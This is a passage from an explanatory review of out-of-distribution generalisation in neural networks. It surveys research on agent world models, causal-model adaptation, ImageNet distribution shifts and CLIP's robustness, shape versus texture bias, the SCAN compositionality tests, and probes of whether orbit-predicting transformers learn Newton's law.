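*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

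The agent's choices then determine every transition probability P to within

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again uses a switching point. Suppose an action opens a stuck door 30% of the time. The agent must choose between two goals: that the door opens at most k times in 50 attempts, or that it opens more than k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 14 and "at most k" from k = 15, which gives an estimate of about 15/50 for the probability. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0, the formula bounds the error at 6.5 percentage points at depth 101 and 0.65 points at depth 10,001.

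This result depends on planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which it can do without knowing how likely that is.

They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumptions because it failed completely at some goals at every depth. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent mastered deeper goals. The theorem therefore seems to hold approximately for some less reliable agents, at least in a small environment.

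Competence at one goal implies much less knowledge of the environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy that is optimal for a single reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's roughly 2,000 transition probabilities.

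The original goal theorem assumed that the agent observes the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and reduced the number of goals the agent must master. An agent that randomises must still learn its environment, though the model recovered from it is less accurate.

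The 2024 theorem is more relevant to out-of-distribution generalisation, however, because it concerns changed environments. Richens and colleagues show that coping with them requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can plan well by predicting them together. It needs to know which influences the other only when someone intervenes on one of them.

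### Do causal models adapt faster?

The theorems concern agents that do well without retraining. A network can also adapt by training on data from after the shift, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the true causal model would adapt fastest. If X causes Y, the causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), while the reversed model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both can fit the original data perfectly. If the shift changes P(X), training has to update only that part of the causal model but both parts of the reversed model.

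Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that this is only partly right. They gave each variable K possible values. After a change to the cause, the causal model has K numbers to update and the reversed model has K² + K, or 20 against 420 when K = 20. They proved that the reversed model's squared distance from its new optimum is at least K times larger at the start, and this distance largely determines how fast a model learns.

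After an intervention on the effect, the reversed model sometimes starts closer to its target. In simulations with K = 20, the reversed model adapted faster when the researchers drew the original probabilities in one standard way, but neither model was consistently faster when they used another method. With the first method, the causal model was still faster on average over an equal mix of interventions on the cause and the effect.

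More variables seem to help the causal model. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared networks on simulated data with 10 or 20 variables. Networks that predicted each variable only from its direct causes adapted fastest and did best with little data. Their advantage was larger when the graph had few arrows, probably because more irrelevant variables can then mislead a network without the graph.

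The benefit also depends on what the network can observe. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a model without a causal graph matched the out-of-distribution error of one with a graph when both had full information about the environment. The graph helped when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed.

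## Image classifiers tested on changed images

Researchers have studied distribution shift in image classifiers for longer than in any other kind of neural network. Most of this work starts from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including breeds of dog, tools and household objects. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test photographs for which its first choice of category is right.

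Several groups have built test sets that keep some or all of ImageNet's categories but change the pictures:

- ImageNetV2 has new photographs, which researchers collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from odd viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.
- ImageNet Sketch has black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions.
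- ImageNet-A has photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. (ResNets are a common family of image networks, and the number gives the count of layers.)
- Corrupted versions of ImageNet add noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression to the original test photographs.

The right label for a given picture doesn't depend on the test set, so these are all covariate shifts.

### Accuracy before and after the shift

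In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of the classifiers, 78 were standard models, trained only on ImageNet without special measures to make them robust. All 78 did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both.

A standard model's accuracy on ImageNet still predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (a straight-line fit gave r² = 1.00 after rounding). On ObjectNet, a straight line explained 95% of the variation between models.

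As newer models improved on ImageNet, they also improved on ImageNetV2, so what they had learned was useful on other photographs too. This had been in doubt because researchers had spent years improving their models against the same ImageNet test set, and the gains might have been specific to it. But among standard models, changing the architecture made little difference to a model's accuracy after the shift beyond what its ImageNet score predicted.

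### Effective robustness

This regularity makes raw scores hard to interpret. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% after a shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The second model has the higher score on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

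where acc₁ is its accuracy before the shift, acc₂ is its accuracy after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts. They fit the line to standard models only. Before fitting it, they convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

One of the best models in the study was EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, which Google trained with 300 million extra images. Its accuracy was 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. For a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, a, the line predicts a fall of 8.6 points. So

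ρ = (a − 7.5) − (a − 8.6) = 1.1 points

The expected loss was therefore only about an eighth smaller with the extra images. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than the line predicts (ρ = −0.23).

The amount of training data seems to matter less than its source. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell on both the original and the shifted images, but effective robustness did not change. Adding data from other sources sometimes increased effective robustness. Most training methods meant to improve robustness did not improve results on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, even when they helped with corrupted images.

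A model can also have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on changed images than an ordinarily trained one. Adversarial training alters each training image by a tiny amount, chosen to mislead the network, and trains the network to give the right label anyway. On one test of small changes between video frames, networks trained this way averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50s among them averaged 8.5 points lower on the changed frames than they would have with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness and recommend checking it alongside effective robustness.

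On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points above its ordinarily trained counterpart. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage account, because adversarial training adds no paintings or cartoons to the data and changes only which features of the photographs the network can rely on.

### CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that scored far above the line on several test sets. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that a picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's photographs without training on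 ImageNet's labels, an approach known as zero-shot classification.

OpenAI's *CLIP* compares the model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
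| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Standard models such as this ResNet-101 lie close to the line, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, CLIP's effective robustness is about five times NoisyStudent's.

The gap on ImageNet-A is misleadingly large. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and a ResNet-101 has a similar design and tends to make similar mistakes. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks slightly more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A.

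CLIP's advantage also depends on the type of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirmed the advantage on naturally occurring shifts, but found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models on the benchmark's artificially altered images.

A more basic problem is that the test images may not be out of distribution for CLIP. A drawing of a cat is very different from the photographs in ImageNet, but it may be ordinary for CLIP because the web is full of drawings. OpenAI looked for overlap between the training data and the tests, but *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders can't check the analysis because the company has not released the data.

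### Where CLIP's advantage came from

CLIP had far more training data than earlier classifiers, the data came from a different source, and it learned by matching images with captions instead of from category labels. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these possible explanations for CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

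Fang and colleagues found the original Flickr text for several hundred thousand of ImageNet's photographs. They trained CLIP-style models on these photographs with the text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with category labels. At a given accuracy on ImageNet's own test images, both kinds of model were about equally accurate on changed images, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from captions was therefore not enough to make a model robust, and they concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more varied training data.

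*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same contrast. CLIP models trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Fine-tuning robust CLIP models on ImageNet made them less robust, but they remained clearly more robust than networks trained on ImageNet from the start.

Both accounts can explain why variety helps. On the coverage account, CLIP does well on drawings because its training data contained similar drawings. On the structure account, varied pictures force a network to learn what cats have in common across photographs, cartoons and toys, and that knowledge applies to new kinds of picture. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to remove pictures from the training data and retrain the model.

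### Removing pictures from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues filtered LAION, a public collection of hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training picture, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. The remaining data gave CLIP no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet gives an ordinary classifier.

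CLIP models trained on the reduced data lost accuracy on some test sets, but their overall performance stayed high. This is evidence against the simplest coverage explanation, that CLIP succeeds because it trained on near-copies of the test images. However, the reduced data still contained many drawings, including drawings of the same kinds of object as in the test images.

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed whole styles from CLIP's training data. They extracted two collections from LAION, one of natural photographs and one of renditions such as drawings and paintings, and trained separate CLIP models on them. They found that much of CLIP's performance on each style depended on training pictures in that style, and concluded that training on web-scale data had mostly given an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

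CLIP can recognise a drawing of a cat without having trained on a near-copy of it, but it does much worse if it has trained on no drawings at all. What it learned from some drawings carries over to others, which favours the structure account, but much less carries over from photographs to drawings, which favours the coverage account.

A defender of the structure account can object that photographs alone may not contain enough information for a network to learn the right rule. In photographs, a cat's outline nearly always comes with fur, so training only on photographs does little to make a network rely on the outline, which survives in a drawing, rather than the fur, which doesn't. If so, removing every drawing from the training data removes the evidence for the rule as well as the similar cases.

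Experiments with viewpoints give some support to this objection. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the variety of the training data matters as well as its size and the network's architecture. In one experiment, networks were trained on some combinations of object and viewpoint, then tested on recognising the objects in the combinations left out. They did better when the training set covered more combinations, even with no more pictures, so they were learning something about objects that held across viewpoints.

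### Shape, texture and shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as fur, that predicts the right answer in training but not after a shift. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues tested how much networks depend on textures like fur. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the silhouette of a cat filled in with the cracked grey skin of an elephant. People nearly always went by shape and answered "cat", whereas four standard networks tended to go by texture and answer "elephant", according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019).

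ImageNet's labels don't determine whether a network should classify by shape or by texture. The two nearly always agree in photographs, so both rules fit the training data about equally well, like the two rules that fit Marcus's even numbers. The networks relied on texture because their inductive bias favoured it.

Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. They tested networks on images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Counting only the answers that matched one or the other, a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs matched the shape 22% of the time, compared with 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ones.

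Different training data greatly changed a ResNet-50's answers, which suggests that texture bias can be at least partly trained away. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias is rooted in the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture and combine the results layer by layer. That would mean more data can't remove it. A ResNet-50 is a network of this type, so the result is evidence against this view. Kayyam could still be right about recognising a whole shape, because a network can pass the cat-and-elephant test by picking up short stretches of outline, such as an ear.

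*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) criticises such tests for setting shape against texture, when a model might use both well or both badly. It instead measures whether a model recognises both images in a pair that has the same local texture but has its parts arranged to show different objects, so local texture alone can't distinguish them. Scores varied widely across 86 models, and the best were transformers, a newer architecture, that had learned from captions or unlabelled pictures. This suggests that not all vision networks share the problem, but the result can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

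### Comparisons with people

People still have an advantage when shape is the only cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. People identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Five leading networks averaged 35% for shape and 27% for texture. The tasks differed, since people were told which cue to report, whereas the networks assigned probabilities to categories. However, people's score for shape alone was higher than the networks' scores for shape and texture added together.

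In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. Some images were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third set filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the internal details but removed the overall outline. Whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks did worse than people. No network fully reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions.

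None of the surveyed network designs, as trained, matched people on silhouettes. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents this as a structural problem that more data would not solve, but a survey of existing networks can't establish that.

Other results suggest that training matters a good deal. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures of everyday objects broken into fragments. Most networks scored barely above chance, but those trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the camera's movement matched people in tests of three-dimensional perception. This skill differs from naming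 a silhouette, though it also depends on shape.

Billions of web images probably include many silhouettes and line drawings, so a network trained on them may not be generalising beyond its training data when it recognises one. People have also seen shadows, road signs and picture books since childhood. None of these experiments gave people and networks the same experience, so the human advantage on silhouettes is not clear evidence that people generalise further from what they have seen.

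### Vision-language models

Newer systems, called vision-language models, accept pictures and text together and answer questions in words. It is even harder to say which images are out of distribution for these models, because most developers don't publish their training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore use an indirect definition. They count an object as out of distribution if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an unusual form, because they argue that training captions mostly describe the main subject in its usual form.

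To find such objects, Lin and colleagues used models similar to CLIP to score how well each picture matched the name of an object in it, and people then checked the selection. The test has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. The scoring models agreed in flagging around 18,000 of these, which form a hard set, and disagreed on the other 22,000, which form an easier set. The researchers tested ten leading vision-language models, which performed noticeably worse than on ordinary images, even though the object categories were common.

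This drop is difficult to interpret because Lin and colleagues selected pictures that other networks handled poorly, as was done for ImageNet-A. A cup half-hidden at the edge of a kitchen scene may be rare in training captions, but it is also harder to see. They report negligible overlap in meaning between their items and the training data of open models, which supports the claim that the items are unfamiliar. But the items might still be harder than ordinary images, even for a model that had learned the right rule. People's scores on the same items would help to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, as they did for ImageNetV2.

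## New combinations of known commands

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity, meaning that the ability to handle one combination of parts comes with the ability to handle other combinations of the same parts. They argued that neural networks don't guarantee it, because nothing forces a network to represent John, Mary and loving separately. A network could therefore handle one of the two sentences and not the other.

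*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the argument with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table could list all four, but one listing only three would be just as easy to make. A system that stores a, b and R together with a rule for combining them gets all four automatically, unless someone adds an exception. The argument is about why minds are systematic, so a network that behaved systematically would not refute it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) note in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*.

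Out-of-distribution generalisation, however, concerns behaviour, which is easy to test. An experimenter can train a network on all the parts and some of the combinations, then test it on the rest.

### The SCAN test

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, to test whether networks can follow new combinations of known commands. A network reads a command in simplified English and writes out a sequence of actions. In one version of the test, the training data includes every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" appears only on its own.

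- Training item: "walk twice" → WALK WALK
- Test item: "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP

Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time. They used several splits, or ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets.

| Split | Test commands | Best design overall | Best design on this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
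| "Turn left" | Combinations with "turn left", which appears only alone in training | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Length | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | Combinations with "jump", which appears only alone in training | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The networks could do well on the random split without learning the grammar, because the parts of a random test command usually appear in training too. For example, the network had never trained on the whole test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", but it had trained on many others that contained large parts of it. The other splits remove that kind of help, and the accuracy of the same design falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

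The difference between "turn left" and "jump" is especially informative, because a network that had learned the grammar should treat them alike. The network probably did better on "turn left" because the action for it occurs throughout the training data, for example in "walk left", which means turning left and then walking. The action JUMP occurs only in response to the single word "jump". Even on "turn left", the network made odd errors, such as getting "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

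The "jump" split is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A rule on which "jump" combines differently would fit the data equally well. Lake and Baroni therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. The best network got 38% of the other combinations right with 8 added, 78% with 16, and 88% with 32. This gradual improvement fits the coverage account better than the structure account, because a learner that already had rules for "twice" and "around" should need only an example or two to apply them to "jump".

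The networks fail on longer commands partly because they stop too early. When the researchers forced them to produce the right number of actions, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best design on this split, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best design overall.

Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, can fail in the same way as recurrent networks. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small two-layer transformers got none of the "jump" test commands right under any of the training schedules tried.

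### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got a standard transformer to pass tests of this kind using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. The method trains the network to work out new languages rather than to learn a single one.

Each training episode uses a small, randomly generated language. Four of its words stand for colours and three are instructions. If "dax" means red and "fep" means "repeat the colour before this three times", then "dax fep" means red, red, red. The network receives 14 worked examples and has to translate new phrases. The next episode gives the words new meanings, so memorising the old ones doesn't help. After 100,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on a language they had held back from training.

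They also tested 25 people on that language, using the same 14 examples and 10 new phrases. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network was correct 82.4% of the time when its answers were drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigned, and 100% of the time when it gave its most probable answer. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. The researchers had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate, which makes the match between 80.7% and 82.4% less impressive.

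A variant of the method also reached 99.8% accuracy on SCAN's "jump" split, compared with 0.7% for the same architecture without meta-learning. Its accuracy on the length split was zero.

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The main objection is that practising on 100,000 episodes brings the test inside the training distribution. "Dax fep" may be a new combination relative to the 14 examples, but it belongs to a language of the same kind as those in the training episodes. Lake and Baroni accept much of this. They say that the method works when a new episode is in distribution with respect to the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone won't make a standard network generalise to episodes outside that distribution.

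Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, measured how similar the test languages were to the training languages. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during training. In 178 of them, the three instructions had the same combination of forms as in a training language, and only the words and colours differed. Only one of the 200 contained an instruction with a new form.

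Willkomm and colleagues then retrained the network and varied the phrases. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, although both lengths occurred in training. Accumulating errors can't easily explain this drop, because if each word carried the same independent risk of error, 98.4% on two words would imply about 94% on eight. The network also failed to chain two instructions that it could carry out separately. On nine-word phrases, one word longer than any in training, accuracy was 16.3%.

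Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar limits in Lake and Baroni's own network. Its training languages included instructions to repeat a colour between two and eight times. It couldn't learn "repeat nine times" from examples, which might only mean that it hadn't been trained on such long answers. But it couldn't learn "repeat once" either. When the researchers retrained the network without any instructions to repeat a colour four times, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", even though its training had included three and five.

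They also tested the network on 100 new phrases in the language that Lake and Baroni had given to people, using every possible assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the phrases and always wrong on 25. A rule for combining words should work equally well for every colour, but on one of the other 24 phrases, the network's accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when it was yellow.

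Nobody has given people these harder tests, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. People also start the experiment with years of practice with language, so the objection about practice partly applies to them too. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become more systematic through practice, though they don't practise on 100,000 artificial languages.

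Meta-learning therefore enabled the network to generalise to new words and new meanings, which it could not have done by memorising phrases. But this generalisation depended heavily on the forms of instruction and phrase lengths it had been trained on.

### Larger models and more varied data

Large language models learn tasks from examples in the prompt without this special practice. GPT-4 got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, but that score is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. It also can't show whether scale itself helps, because the content of GPT-4's training data is unknown. Controlled experiments with smaller networks are more useful for that question.

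*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) built tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Each module was a table of weights, and each task was a small network made by adding the chosen tables together. The network being trained received a description of the task and an input, and had to predict the output. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32, so memorising every combination soon becomes impractical.

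Redhardt and colleagues found that standard networks got better at unseen combinations as they increased the size of the network and the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can handle all the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, though they did not prove that training will find such a network.

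The training data had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the others. If a group does appear only in isolation, several rules can fit the training data equally well, as in the example of squares. SCAN's "jump" split has this gap, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. This supports the objection that the split is unfair, though it doesn't explain why the networks still did poorly after training on eight combinations.

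Variety also matters more than quantity for images. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) trained networks to name two properties of an image, such as an object's colour and shape, using only some of the possible pairings. When training included few pairings, accuracy was 60 to 80 percentage points lower on new pairings than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images. When training covered more than three-quarters of the pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

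Uselis and colleagues also looked at how the networks represented the images. With enough variety, the representation of a red square became close to the sum of one part for "red" and another for "square". This makes new pairings easy, because

red square ≈ red circle + blue square − blue circle

A network with exactly this structure would need only two pairings for each colour and shape to handle all the other pairings. CLIP and DINO, another network with broad pretraining on images, only partly had this structure. They did well on some properties and poorly on others.

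Both studies support the structure account in that networks succeeded on combinations absent from training. In both, the researchers could also identify the parts of a combination from the internal activity of the successful networks. But a network that needs 75 of 100 pairings to get the other 25 right relies heavily on coverage. The conditions were also favourable, because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best stage of training. Redhardt and colleagues' networks needed a smaller share of the combinations, perhaps because they received a description of each task and didn't have to discover the parts from pixels.

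A combination can also look new but have the same effect as one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters into alphabetical order, and another moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. Sorting "cab" gives "abc", which shifts to "bcd". Shifting first gives "dbc", which also sorts to "bcd". The two orders give the same result for any string without a "z", so a network trained on one order can pass a test on the other without combining anything.

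When Pruthi and colleagues removed such equivalents from the test, the accuracy of transformers trained only on final answers dropped to near zero. Transformers trained to write out each intermediate result also did worse when functions appeared in different positions or next to different functions than in training. The same shortcut affects larger models. Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, became much better at predicting the output of new programs when its fine-tuning data included programs equivalent to them.

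### Seeing how a network moves an object

Even when the combinations are truly new, a high score may not show that a network has learned about the parts. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) tested this with two picture tasks modelled on the ARC puzzles. A network receives a picture of a coloured object on a grid and must draw the result of an action. In the Translate task it moves the object in one of two directions, and in the Rotate task it turns the object by 90 or 180 degrees.

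Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations. The training data covered one base combination and the three that differ from it in a single feature. One test set contained combinations that differ from the base in two features, and a harder one contained the combination that differs in all three.

Three standard networks did well on new pictures of the trained combinations. On Translate, the transformer got about 40% of the pictures right when two features were changed, and the other two got at most 10%. When all three features were changed, none of the networks got any right. Two shapes and two colours offer very little variety, so these failures are expected given the results of Uselis and colleagues.

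The researchers also designed two networks that produce the output by copying pixels from the input. One of them got 100% on every Translate test, and the other reached about 80%. On Rotate, both partly solved the test with two features changed, but neither had much success with all three changed.

Because these networks copy each output pixel from the input, the researchers could look up where each one came from. They coloured the output pixels by origin to map everything that had moved. If a network had learned to pick out the object and move it, the object's pixels would have formed a separate group on the map. Instead, the network that scored 100% moved whole rows and columns, including the background. The other network moved large, ragged patches that didn't match the object either.

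Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that success on out-of-distribution tests isn't enough to show that a network has learned features it can recombine. Their example is persuasive, but the network's method does work beyond the training data, because moving rows and columns correctly shifts an object of any shape or colour. However, the researchers had designed the network to favour this method, and it helped little when the object had to turn.

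## Predicting orbits without learning the law of gravity

A network can also predict well by using a rule that works for its training task but not for closely related ones. Astronomy offers a comparison. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of planetary orbits, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity accounts for the same orbits, and also for tides and falling apples. It gives the force between two bodies as

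F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity or something narrower.

### The orbit experiment

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the next position of each body. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved. The test systems came from the same simulator with the same settings as the training systems, so this test involved no distribution shift.

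To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose a description of the world that the network might have learned. For Newtonian mechanics, this is the state of each planet, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make a small dataset in which the right answers depend only on that state.
3. Fine-tune the network on the dataset and record its answers for other inputs.
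4. Repeat this with many datasets, and compare the answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Many rules can fit a small dataset, so the network's inductive bias determines its answers on other inputs. If the network represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities, it should give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state. Across 100 datasets of 100 examples each, it often gave different answers for such planets, and it also gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

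Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They had rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels out the masses, so the network needed only positions, which it already had. The oracle, which relied on the two labelled points with the most similar states, did well.

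They then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They ran symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's predictions (F is proportional to this) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
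| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. Under the second, the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest, whereas under Newton's law, halving the distance alone quadruples the force. When the program ran on the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which resembles Freeborn's "fractured understanding". But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly noise. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network uses several laws of its own.

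The comparison with the oracle was also uneven, because the oracle received the masses directly, while the network could hardly have inferred a planet's mass from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier star. In a second experiment, which partly answers this objection, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, so that both moved noticeably. The formula they recovered, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

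They also gave three leading language models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other points were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a network can fail this kind of test even if it has learned the law in some form.

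### What the probe can miss

Vafa and colleagues' results for the board game Othello raise a similar doubt. They trained networks on the moves of millions of games, and the transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned each network on a few examples. They measured how often it gave the same answer to different sequences of moves that led to the same board, and different answers when the boards differed. On these measures, the transformer did no better than a transformer with no previous training on Othello.

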